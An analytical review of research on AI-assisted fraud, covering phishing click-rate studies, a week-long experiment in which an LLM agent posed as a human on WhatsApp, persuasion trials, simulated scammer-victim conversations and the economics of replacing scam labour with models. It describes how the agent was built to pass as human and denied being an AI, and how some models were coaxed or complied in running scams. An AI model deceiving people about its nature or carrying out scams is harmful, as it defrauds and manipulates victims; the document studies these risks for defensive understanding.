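At the start of 2023, personalised phishing by LLM was mostly limited to demonstrations. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write emails addressed to more than 600 British members of parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. One example appealed to a Labour politician's trade-union family. Hazell judged the emails realistic, though exaggerated or contrived in places, and calculated that each cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell didn't send them to the politicians, so the study showed that someone could produce such emails in bulk but didn't test whether anyone would click.

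Hazell describes SNAP_R, a system which wrote Twitter phishing messages before the current generation of LLMs. In a small experiment, it worked six times as fast as a person and got a similar click rate, but building it took considerable expertise.

Later in 2023, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024), in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, tested emails on 112 people recruited around universities. The personal details used in the emails came from a sign-up questionnaire that asked participants about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they read. Some emails were written by people using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email credible, relevant and in line with what the reader is used to. Click rates were 19–28% for generic phishing, 30–44% for GPT-4's emails, 69–79% for the emails people wrote with the V-Triad, and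 43–81% for emails that combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad. In a magazine article on the same experiment, Heiding and colleagues gave single figures of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the human method and 62% for the combination.

Human-written emails therefore did clearly better in 2023, but a year later the same group found a tie. AI did improve in between. The researchers judged that 71% of the AI emails in the second experiment needed no changes, compared with 25% in the first. The click rates are weaker evidence that AI caught up. The AI's rate rose from 37% to 54%, but the human rate fell from 74% to 54%, so more than half of the gap closed because the human emails did worse. That fall was probably due to differences between the two sets of volunteers and emails. A firmer sign of progress is that the 2023 system needed a questionnaire, while the later one found most of its facts by itself.

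The 11-month university study also compared people with an LLM, though less directly. People wrote the October emails and GPT-4 wrote the November ones. Bethany and colleagues found that 26.6% of staff clicked in October and 16.7% in November. The shares who then typed their details into a fake page were almost equal, at 7.3% for the human emails and 6.8% for GPT-4's. When the email seemed to come from a supervisor, 10.0% entered their details after a GPT-4 email and 7.7% after a human one.

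The topic of the emails changed along with their author. In October the supervisor asked for pictures for a presentation, and in November for party suggestions. Staff who entered their details in October also received training before the next round. The study shows that GPT-4 could write phishing that works on a real workforce, but it can't separate the effect of the author from the effects of the topic and the month.

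### Older people

Most of these experiments were run at universities, whose staff and students are not typical of fraud victims. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), Reuters reporters worked with Heiding to test emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. About 11% of the volunteers clicked.

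*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that each volunteer got between one and three emails, 268 in total, and that 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the people but only 4.5% of the emails. The rate per email is the right one to compare with the benchmark Reuters quotes from the security company Proofpoint. Employees of Proofpoint's clients fell for 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails sent to them in a year. By this measure, the chatbots' emails did slightly worse than ordinary training emails, though on a very different group of people.

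Nobody in the Reuters test got a human-written email, so it can't show whether AI made the phishing more effective. Emails from Meta's chatbot drew 8 of the 12 clicks and those from OpenAI's drew none, but the test wasn't designed to compare chatbots and the numbers are too small to rank them. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which Heiding and Lermen point out may have made them more cautious. The test does show that some older people will click on phishing emails written by widely available chatbots, which took little persuasion to write them.

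### The studies side by side

| Study | Sample | Model | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 staff of a German university | Small open-weight models; GPT-4o for the generic email | Generic emails by a person and an LLM; personalised emails by an expert | Personalised: LLM 10.0%, expert 24.2%. Generic: LLM 3.7%, person 4.1% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 experiment | 101 volunteers around universities | GPT-4o for research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing | Adapted spam; one shared email by experts | Spam 12%, experts 54%, AI alone 54%, AI with human help 56% |
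| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 experiment | 112 volunteers around universities | GPT-4 | Generic phishing; emails by people using the V-Triad | Generic 19–28%, GPT-4 30–44%, people 69–79%, combined 43–81% |
| Bethany and colleagues | About 9,000 staff of an American university | GPT-4 | Human-written emails on other topics, a month earlier | Clicks: people 26.6%, GPT-4 16.7%. Details entered: 7.3% and 6.8% |
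| Heiding and Lermen, with Reuters | 108 older volunteers | Five chatbots | None | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails |
| Hazell | Over 600 British politicians, none contacted | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None | No clicks measured |

### Why the rates differ so much

Fully automated emails had a click rate of 54% in one of these experiments and 10% in another. The quality of the models may explain some of this difference, but factors unrelated to AI can change click rates just as much. In the 11-month study, before any LLM was involved, the monthly rate ranged from 2.3% in August to 26.6% in October among much the same workforce. The August emails were about resetting passwords and updating payment information, while the October emails seemed to come from a supervisor or the human resources department.

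Expectations also affect how often people click. The 101 volunteers had signed up to receive emails, while the staff in Braunschweig had just been warned about phishing. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who weren't warned clicked more often. The offer of a research project was also unusually well suited to a group of students and researchers, some of whom said they were looking for one.

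Some people are consistently easier to deceive. Bethany and colleagues followed staff who had typed their details into the fake page in October and then received training. When the supervisor emails came in November, between 21% and 25% of them entered their details again, compared with about 10% of all recipients. The researchers took this as a sign that the training was inadequate. But everyone in this group had already fallen for one email, and without a similar group that got no training, it's impossible to tell how much worse they would have done untrained. A study that recruits more people like them will report a higher rate, whichever model wrote the emails.

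For these reasons, comparing click rates from different studies makes little sense. The useful comparisons are between groups in the same experiment, where the people, the warnings and, ideally, the topics are the same.

### From a click to a loss

Some newer studies ask people about emails instead of measuring clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, from May 2026, asked people to rate how suspicious they found LLM-written emails and real phishing emails, because testing such messages on their actual targets raises substantial ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked what people would do with emails that used increasing amounts of information about their workplace. These answers can help explain why a message seems genuine, but someone who calls an email convincing in a survey may still delete it at work.

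A click is closer to real harm, but the victim still has to enter a password or card number, and the criminal still has to get the money out. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the Reuters test had earlier given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

The share of people who enter their details after clicking varies widely. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, 21% of those who clicked on the human-written supervisor email entered their details, compared with 44% for GPT-4's supervisor emails and 5% for its campus food email. Judged by clicks alone, the human-written supervisor email would have seemed the most effective, although GPT-4's supervisor emails collected details from a larger share of recipients.

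Nobody has a credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment, according to Heiding and colleagues. For their calculations, they used figures from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. If 1,000 emails drew 540 clicks, there would be about 3 paying victims at the lowest rate, 13 at the median and 43 at the highest. These rates may not apply to phishing, because someone who has fallen for the email might be easier to deceive again, or might become suspicious as soon as the page opens.

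A few successful attacks can be expensive for an organisation even if most clicks do no harm. In the first half of 2023, real attackers took over seven accounts at the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, and tried to divert payments to an overseas account. The university put its own cost at $73,500, with more than 2,000 hours of staff time spent on the response.

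## Whether a chatbot can keep up a scam conversation and win trust

A model that writes a convincing phishing email could still fail to keep up the weeks of conversation that romance-baiting requires. Gressel and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. After interviewing scam compound insiders, they did an experiment on people who didn't know that one of their chat partners was an AI.

### A week on WhatsApp

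The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from one university's community and its wider network. Four took part only in a pilot. Of the 32 who started the main experiment, 22 finished. Those 22 came from 12 countries, and most had a university degree.

The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to chat with two partners in English, using only text messages, for at least 15 minutes a day with each over seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an LLM agent, which the volunteers learned only after the week ended.

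Both partners followed a general plan that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, although the conversations stayed platonic. The agent began the week with subjects such as food, hobbies and childhood memories, then became more personal. One day it said it was sick, to draw sympathy. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake trading platform that a real scammer would recommend.

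Every volunteer chatted with both the AI and a person. Some people trust everyone more than others do, but that affects their scores for both partners and so mostly cancels out. This lets a small experiment detect differences that it would miss if half the volunteers had met only the AI and half only a person.

### Making a chatbot text like a person

People would have recognized an ordinary chatbot almost immediately by its instant, polished replies and poor memory. Gressel and colleagues also found that models were too consistent and logical to pass for people, who have quirks and contradict themselves.

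The researchers addressed these problems with software built around the model. One program made the replies look more like casual texts and delayed them. Another detected long silences, after which a separate LLM call assessed whether the volunteer seemed open to more conversation or had already said goodnight. The agent wrote again only if a message seemed welcome. To give the agent a memory, the software summarised each day's chat. The agent started the next day with those summaries, the latest messages, its character's life story and a plan for the day. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the conversation, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries and took over during outages. Both models are now far behind the best available.

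The agent still made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name and introducing itself a second time. An apology for being forgetful was enough to excuse these lapses, presumably because people forget names too. Other suspicions arose because the partner seemed to know so much. One volunteer asked if the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. Nearly all the volunteers who had doubts decided they were talking to a person.

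After the trust survey, the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty answered correctly, whereas guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed real differences between their partners. Gressel and colleagues put the result down to hindsight, which is plausible, since people who learn there was an AI will reinterpret oddities they had explained away during the week.

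### Trust, messages and the app

Volunteers completed short questionnaires from earlier research once for each partner, answering on a five-point scale. The AI scored higher on every measure, but the evidence for a difference was stronger on some than on others. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if people trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

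| Measure | What the questions ask | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would want to listen, and would never exploit knowing what hurts you | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats left you feeling connected, more positive or less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises and turn up to a meeting | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Whether you could trust the partner and share personal details | 0.085 |
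| Overall trust | The average of these scores | 0.007 |

The AI's lead was clearest on warmth, and it is uncertain whether people also found it more dependable. This pattern suits romance-baiting, which relies on affection, better than a furniture-sale scam, in which the victim mainly has to trust a stranger to deliver.

Volunteers also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. The paper calls this "nearly 2x", but those shares would mean the AI received between 2.3 and 4 times as many messages as the human partner. Several volunteers praised the AI as a listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

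The most widely quoted result is the compliance rate. When asked to install the app, 46% of volunteers did so for the AI and 18% for the human partner, or about 10 people against 4. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate significantly higher but give no p-value for the difference. The 0.007 that often appears next to the compliance rates is the p-value for the trust scores. Whether the difference in compliance is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, it gives about 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference.

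### Which way the experiment leans

The choice of human partners probably favoured the AI more than any other part of the design. The partners were university staff who chatted as part of their normal jobs, with two days of training and some feedback after the pilot, and they had little reason to care whether anyone installed an app. A worker in a scam compound may have months of practice, and faces violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a real syndicate can probably do better than these partners did.

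The human partners and the AI also recommended different apps, each with its own cover story. The humans recommended a puzzle game, and the AI recommended a productivity tool. From the fifth day, the AI's character talked about helping a friend improve the tool, so by the seventh day, installing it looked like a small favour to someone the volunteer liked. A puzzle game may have been less appealing whoever suggested it. The difference in apps could have helped either side, but it seems more likely to have helped the AI. The trust scores are better evidence than the compliance rates because they cover the whole week and so are less affected by this difference.

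Almost a third of the volunteers left before the end. The researchers say these people lacked time or interest, but it is hard to tell whether they lost interest because of how the chats were going. Those who stayed were probably keener on chatting with strangers, which would raise the compliance rate for both the AI and the human partner. Even if all 10 who left had refused both requests, the AI would still lead, with a rate of 31% against 13% for the human partner. The measured lead would be too large only if people who disliked the AI were especially likely to quit.

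Both compliance rates are almost certainly higher than a scammer could expect. The volunteers knew they were in a university study, and their partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so they had good reason to think that the app was safe or that trying it was part of the job. No money was at stake. The volunteers also had to chat for 15 minutes a day, while most people who get a "wrong number" text never reply. We can't infer from this whether the gap between the AI and the human partner would be larger or smaller in a real scam.

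Gressel and colleagues argue that their result is conservative because people around a university are likely to know more about technology than typical victims. That may be true of how easily the AI fooled participants, but it doesn't follow that older or lonelier people would prefer the AI to a human scammer by the same margin. The sample was also small, and small experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate its size.

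Later writers have often dropped these qualifications. No scammers took part in the experiment, and Gressel and colleagues conclude only that LLMs "may match humans in building emotional trust". Yet *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) calls the compliance rates "direct empirical evidence" that generative AI already outperforms human operators. A trade press article, Gaetano's *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (2026), puts the advantage at 2.5 times in its headline and describes the harmless app as "sketchy".

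The experiment is much better evidence that an AI can keep up a conversation and win trust at all. An agent built on 2025 models kept up 22 friendships for a week, and nearly everyone took it for a person until the researchers told them otherwise. The weakness of the human partners doesn't affect that finding. But many of these scams last for months, which gives contradictions more time to appear in a character's story.

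### Why people might feel closer to an AI

A larger experiment by another team had a similar result. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied 492 students in Germany. Each student spent about 15 minutes trading answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner, a method psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google model, writing as invented students. Afterwards, participants rated on a nine-point scale how close they felt to their partner.

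On personal and emotional questions, students who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to real people (4.48 against 3.85 on average). On small talk, real people scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers had expected real people to score higher on both, especially on emotional subjects.

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it revealed more about itself. Its answers contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who used more of these words. This helps to explain why Gressel and colleagues' agent did best on emotional trust. It also suggests that AI may not have the same advantage over real scammers. The human answers came from students in a laboratory, who had no reason to reveal intimate details to a stranger. Scam workers already have playbooks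 with instructions to invent a tragic past and share it.

The effect was small, and the students weren't really having a conversation, because the researchers had collected every answer in advance and the partner never responded to what a student wrote. The students also played a game in which they could trust the partner with real money, which would have been more relevant to fraud. Nearly half of them handed over the maximum, which left so little room for differences that the researchers dropped the game from their analysis.

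Students also revealed slightly more about themselves to the AI, which would be useful in the Hook stage, when scammers assess a victim. Zhan and Such tested this more directly in a randomised trial with 502 people (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, 2025). Chatbots designed to draw out personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary ones. Social approaches worked best, and users did not find them especially risky.

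### Persuading people to part with money

None of these experiments shows that an AI can talk people into paying. The best evidence on that comes from charity fundraising. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders were far stronger than the university staff in the WhatsApp study.

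For the donation experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers to compete against Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or the AI, typically for about 10 minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

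The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with that group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts. With more than 2,500 people in the two main groups, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Here the human persuaders were professionals and the participants gave up real money, which answers two of the main objections to the WhatsApp experiment. But the money was a bonus of at most £1 that they had just received. They were giving it to a famous charity in a study run by researchers, so they had little reason to suspect a trick. The AI could succeed by giving facts about what a donation does. A scammer has to defend a lie to someone who might search the web, phone a relative or ask for proof, and who may be risking their savings.

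The chat system also put the canvassers at a disadvantage that scammers can avoid. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human chats, so the canvassers had to type every message from scratch, while workers in scam compounds paste from scripts.

Another experiment suggests that an AI may be less persuasive when it poses as a person. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI compete with champion debaters to change people's views on political issues. The AI won, even after the debaters had spent eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. When the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and limited its messages to about 50 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

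An AI posing as a lover on WhatsApp has to accept roughly the same limits, because a person can't type 300 words in a second. It therefore couldn't supply the many facts that made the AI so persuasive about politics. Gressel and colleagues' agent evidently had a different advantage, since it did well with short, delayed messages about food and family. The restricted AI also still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, after coaching, and most scammers could manage with much less skill. An AI posing as an investment adviser or customer service desk might not need the limits, since customers of such services expect long, instant answers.

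Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at whether participants noticed false claims in the political conversations. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether participants felt the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to changes of mind as accurate ones. These were mostly strangers discussing policy with nothing at stake, and people may check more carefully before sending a large sum. Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that scam victims will notice when an AI invents something.

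The effect on donations didn't last. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and there was no detectable difference in donations between those who had talked to the AI, to a canvasser or to neither. This may matter less to a scammer than to a charity that wants regular donors, because a scammer has to persuade the victim only until the payment goes through, and in a long scam the conversation continues every day.

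### When the victim is also a model

Experiments like these are slow, expensive and limited by ethics, so many researchers have used pretend victims instead.

In an early study of phone scams, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o's voice to a web browser and had it attempt five common scams, five times each. It completed 36% of the attempts, including one in which it obtained a login by phone and moved money out of a real bank account. Many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password. But a researcher played a gullible victim who readily gave the details, so the result shows only that the software could carry out the steps. The following year, Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents*, added memory and a range of persuasive tactics, and turned the scripts into lifelike speech, but the people being persuaded were still simulated.

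More recent studies usually have one model play the scammer and another play the victim, as in Squire's marketplace test, which lets researchers run thousands of conversations without harming anyone. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. They paired eight models in every combination and based the scams on ten types of fraud described by China's Ministry of Public Security. A conversation ended when the scam succeeded, the victim identified it, something broke down, or ten turns had passed.

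The scams succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of conversations. The simulated victim recognised the scam in roughly a third of conversations, and many others reached the ten-turn limit. The difference between these success rates and the 46% from the WhatsApp experiment doesn't show that AI scammers are much less dangerous than they seemed, or that AI victims are much more careful than people. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their success rates to estimate how well real scams work. The simulated scammer had to reach its goal within ten turns, which is less than a day of romance-baiting. The simulation also left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play the scammer from the first message.

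The conversations are more useful for studying tactics. The victim tended to stall when the scammer created urgency, and to check through another channel when the scammer claimed authority. These patterns differed between the two languages even with the same models, which suggests that a safety test in English alone would miss some of them. The simulation can't show whether people in China and Britain differ in the same ways.

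In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tried to make the victims more lifelike. They gave each one a written description based on one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. In 900 simulated conversations, an attacker posing as a recruiter, journalist or funding agency tried to obtain sensitive information. Two people and a model then rated how far each attack had succeeded.

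Highly agreeable simulated victims gave in more often, and so did highly conscientious ones, particularly when the attacker posed as a funding agency. The finding about agreeableness is close to circular, because a model told that a character is trusting and keen to avoid conflict will write a trusting character if it follows its instructions. The result for conscientious victims is more surprising but hard to check. Kumarage and colleagues cite some research in which conscientious people obey official-sounding requests and other research in which careless people fall for phishing, so either result would have matched an earlier study. Researchers would have to test real people to find out which is right.

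Simulated conversations help build defences because the researchers know which ones are malicious. The detectors that Kumarage and colleagues tested performed worst when the attacker had won some trust but not yet obtained any information. Most of a romance-baiting scam also looks like this to an outside observer.

How easily a simulated victim falls for a scam depends heavily on which model researchers choose and how they instruct it. For an educational tool, *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) paired an OpenAI model as the scammer with a Google model as the target, because the OpenAI model was too assertive to make a good victim. The researchers also told the target to be kind and understanding so that it would fall for the scam more easily. Those choices are reasonable for teaching, but different ones would have produced a different success rate.

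Without such instructions, models may be warier than people. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked seven leading models and 1,201 people to advise investors on the same opportunities, some of them fraudulent. The models warned about fraud more consistently. Advising an investor differs from being the target, and a model playing a victim has no loneliness to exploit or savings to lose. But if this caution carries over, simulations in which the model playing the victim lacks such instructions will tend to underestimate how often scams work on people.

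## Whether AI is cheaper than human scam labour

A chatbot that is somewhat less persuasive than a person can still make a scammer more money if it costs much less. How much less persuasive it can be while still making more money depends on how many people reply, how many of them pay and how much they lose.

### The profit on one message

A simple model gives the average profit from sending one opening message:

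profit = r·s·V − m − r·c

Here r is the share of recipients who reply, s is the share of repliers who pay, and V is the average amount taken from each payer. The scammer spends m on messaging each recipient and c on the conversation with each one who replies.

An example with invented numbers shows how much c matters. Suppose 1% of people reply, 2% of those pay, the average take is $500 and a message costs a tenth of a cent. Each message then brings in 10 cents on average. If a conversation costs $15, the scammer spends 15 cents on conversations per message and loses about 5 cents. If a conversation costs $1.50, the scammer makes about 8 cents per message. The scheme is profitable if a conversation costs less than $9.90.

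A cheap chatbot could also be much less persuasive than a person and still make money. At $1.50 a conversation, the scammer in this example breaks even when 0.32% of repliers pay, less than a sixth of the original 2%.

### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

Someone who replies and chats for a week but never pays costs the scammer c. Herley calls these people false positives, the term for healthy patients whom a medical test flags as ill. When real victims are rarer, a scammer has to talk to more false positives for each payment, and a smaller share of potential victims is worth pursuing.

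Herley argues that scammers write about Nigerian fortunes because the story screens out false positives, people who would reply but never pay, at almost no cost. Anyone likely to see through the scam later deletes the first email, so the few who answer are unusually likely to pay. Fox News quoted Herley as saying that a story most people find comical is "an advantage to the attacker, not a disadvantage".

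The table adds an implausible opening to the invented example. Only 0.1% of people reply to it, but 10% of them pay.

| Opening | Profit per message if a conversation costs $15 | Profit per message if a conversation costs $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (1% reply, 2% of them pay) | −5.1 cents | 8.4 cents |
| Implausible (0.1% reply, 10% of them pay) | 3.4 cents | 4.8 cents |

The implausible opening loses half the people who would have paid, but it also avoids nine-tenths of the conversations. It earns more than the plausible opening when each conversation costs more than about $5.60. At $15, only the implausible opening makes money, while at $1.50 the plausible one earns nearly twice as much.

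If Herley is right, scammers who can hold conversations cheaply have a reason to write openings that more people believe, so watching for absurd stories becomes a less useful defence.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on how often different emails succeed. Beginners may send the Nigerian story because it is familiar and they can't afford anything better, while a small number of more believable emails make most of the money. If so, the absurdity was never a filter. But a beginner can easily get a better story from a chatbot, so absurd emails should become less common under either explanation.

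Even if AI made conversation cheap, syndicates would still need to filter targets, because the senior staff who run the Sinker stage of romance-baiting have limited hours. A syndicate could let software chat with nearly everyone who replies, and choose whom to pass on at the end of the Line stage instead of the beginning.

### What people and models cost

The news outlet *Frontier Myanmar* reported that trafficking victims who run romance-baiting scams are "paid" about $722 a month. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of how well LLMs persuade people in debates, converts this to $2.13 an hour, which implies about 339 hours of work a month, or more than 11 hours every day. The study's debates took participants about 15 minutes each. At that wage, a worker's time for one debate would cost 53 cents, about 119 times as much as the study's most expensive LLM method, which cost 0.45 cents.

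That ratio applies to a worker who talks to one person at a time, which scam workers rarely do. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. At $2.13 an hour, an 11-hour shift costs less than $24, or less than 24 cents per person. Koorimannil used software built with AI models, so this is closer to the cost of a worker with AI than of a worker alone.

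In Squire's simulated furniture scam, running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents for each one that ended in an advance payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side. That side cost less than half a cent per advance payment for four of the models (DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) and about 13 cents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose conversations ended in payment much less often.

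Squire's simulated buyers were instructed to want the furniture, so the payment rates are weak evidence of how often real people would pay. The cost per conversation, about 1.5 cents for both sides, is more useful. At that rate, a scammer asking for $35 in advance would cover the cost of the chats if one conversation in 2,300 ended in payment. With a worker paid $2.13 an hour who spent 15 minutes on each buyer, the scammer would need one in 66. Small scams like this gain the most from automation, since a few dollars of labour can use up most of what they earn.

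Phishing needs no conversation, but a similar comparison applies to writing the email. The human expert in Braunschweig could spend seven minutes on each person, which would cost 25 cents even at a trafficked worker's wage of $2.13 an hour, or about $1 per click. If an LLM email cost one cent, which is more than Hazell calculated in 2023, each click would cost about 10 cents. The LLM would be cheaper per click despite getting less than half as many clicks, and real phishing experts charge far more than a trafficked worker's wage.

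### From a dating profile to a bank transfer

In *Cheap Date?* (2026), Francis, Bright and Gallacher asked whether AI agents are a realistic alternative to scam-centre workers for a whole romance scam. They built a simulated online environment with a dating service, a social network and webmail. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), they counted a scam as complete if the agent emailed the target to ask for a bank transfer and included payment details.

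The researchers gave 19 models 10 attempts each, using the same set-up for all of them and not trying to get around refusals. Human reviewers checked the system's judgements of which attempts had succeeded. Only 21 of the 190 attempts succeeded, all by open-weight models. Medium-sized open-weight models complied and were capable enough to run the scam on their own. Very small models weren't capable enough, and the leading closed models generally stopped earlier, which the researchers credit to their safety features.

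A successful attempt used about 20 cents' worth of model time, and the average attempt cost about 30 cents. Francis and colleagues conclude that such models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. If 20 cents is less than a tenth of the human cost, paying a person to do the same work must cost more than $2, which is about an hour's pay at the wage reported from Myanmar.

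A scammer also has to pay for the attempts that fail. If the average of 30 cents covers all 190 attempts, the total was $57, or about $2.70 for each success, which would cancel most or all of the saving. But a real scammer would stop paying for models that refuse or get stuck, so the cost would depend on how reliable the best open-weight models are. The 11% success rate across all 19 models understates that reliability.

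The bigger problem is that the researchers programmed the targets to comply. This let them watch an agent go through every step, but it removed the false positives that make conversation expensive. If one real person in 100 paid, a scammer would need 100 conversations for each payment, or $20 at 20 cents each. That is still very little for a romance scam, but real targets hesitate, disappear for days and ask questions for weeks, which makes conversations longer. Francis and colleagues list longer interactions and less compliant targets among the things to test next.

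### Why insiders said that trafficked workers were cheaper

The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said the opposite, that forced labour still cost less than paying to use a model through an API, which connects software to a provider's model. Most people in the full set of interviews were low-level workers who probably never saw what either option cost, but some were managers and AI specialists. The insiders were also describing real operations, which no simulation can fully reproduce.

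The length of the conversation explains part of the disagreement. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a model must reprocess its instructions and the earlier conversation for every reply. Costs build up quickly over a long relationship, even if the software keeps summaries instead of the full history.

An AI agent that sends a victim 50 replies a day for 60 days, processing 5,000 tokens for each, would process 15 million tokens per victim. A worker on $722 a month who handles 30 victims at once costs about $48 per victim over the same two months. In this invented case, the worker is cheaper than any model that costs more than about $3.20 per million tokens. When Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, syndicates could choose from models that cost more than that and models that cost less.

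Prices have also fallen quickly. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The two-month conversation would have cost $300 at the 2022 price and about $1 at the 2024 price.

Falling prices can't be the whole explanation, because models at 7 cents were already available when those interviews began. They were probably too weak to keep up a romance for two months. By the end of 2026, medium-sized open-weight models could complete the steps in *Cheap Date?*, which suggests that the important change was that cheap models became more capable.

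The syndicates had also ruled out some of the cheapest options. Insiders described strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and three of the four cheapest sellers in Squire's test were Chinese companies. A syndicate could avoid the surveillance risk by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but it would need suitable hardware and people to maintain it.

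The answer also depends on what counts as labour cost. The $722 may overstate what a syndicate pays, since Gressel and colleagues describe compounds that take money back from workers through inflated charges, including one for "breathing seaside air". But wages leave out food, dormitories, guards, recruitment and payments for local protection, all of which a syndicate could reduce if software replaced the typists. A manager who already has a full compound may reasonably ignore most of these costs, because buying access to a model wouldn't reduce what the building costs next month, but someone starting a new operation would have to count them.

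Labour savings also matter less when each victim loses a great deal. Gressel and colleagues report that losses in romance-baiting often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If 1% of the people messaged for two months lose $50,000 each, each conversation brings in $500 on average. Replacing the worker would save at most $48 per conversation, while software that was even 10% worse at getting people to pay would lose the syndicate $50. A profitable syndicate therefore has good reason to wait until it is confident that an agent works as well as its staff, even if the agent is almost free.

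### What stays expensive

Cheaper conversation does little to reduce a scammer's other costs. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers often paid $70 to $100 for an identity to set up a profile. In *Cheap Date?*, each success cost 20 cents, so $70 would pay for 350 of them.

The cost of identities can determine whether the scam in the first example makes money. Suppose the scammer buys one for $85 and the platform closes the account after 1,000 messages. This adds 8.5 cents to the cost of each message, slightly more than the entire profit from the plausible opening with cheap conversation. If the account survives for 10,000 messages, it adds less than a cent. When conversation costs almost nothing, how quickly platforms find and close accounts affects profit much more than a further fall in model prices. Francis and colleagues also list account bans among the subjects for future tests.

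Large operations need equipment to run all these accounts. Elizen, Santos and Sell, in *How AI-accelerated scam infrastructure is commoditizing fraud in the agentic era*, estimate that a phone farm, a collection of phones that operates many accounts at once, costs about $2,790 a month with no upfront payment. That is nearly as much as four workers earn at the reported wage. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made copy of the fake trading platform cost a little over $200, so building one with AI would save very little, even if it cost nothing.

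Moving the money costs more as the scam grows, because mules and launderers usually take a percentage. If they keep half of each payment, the profit in the cheap-conversation example falls from 8.4 cents to 3.4 cents per message. The formula also assumes that the scammer can find enough mules to collect every payment.

*A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) lists six things that help scam centres grow: networked groups, technology and criminal services, money, political protection, people and geopolitics. LLMs mainly replace people and improve the technology. A syndicate with fewer workers might need less protection from local officials because it would be easier to hide, but it would still need launderers and suppliers.

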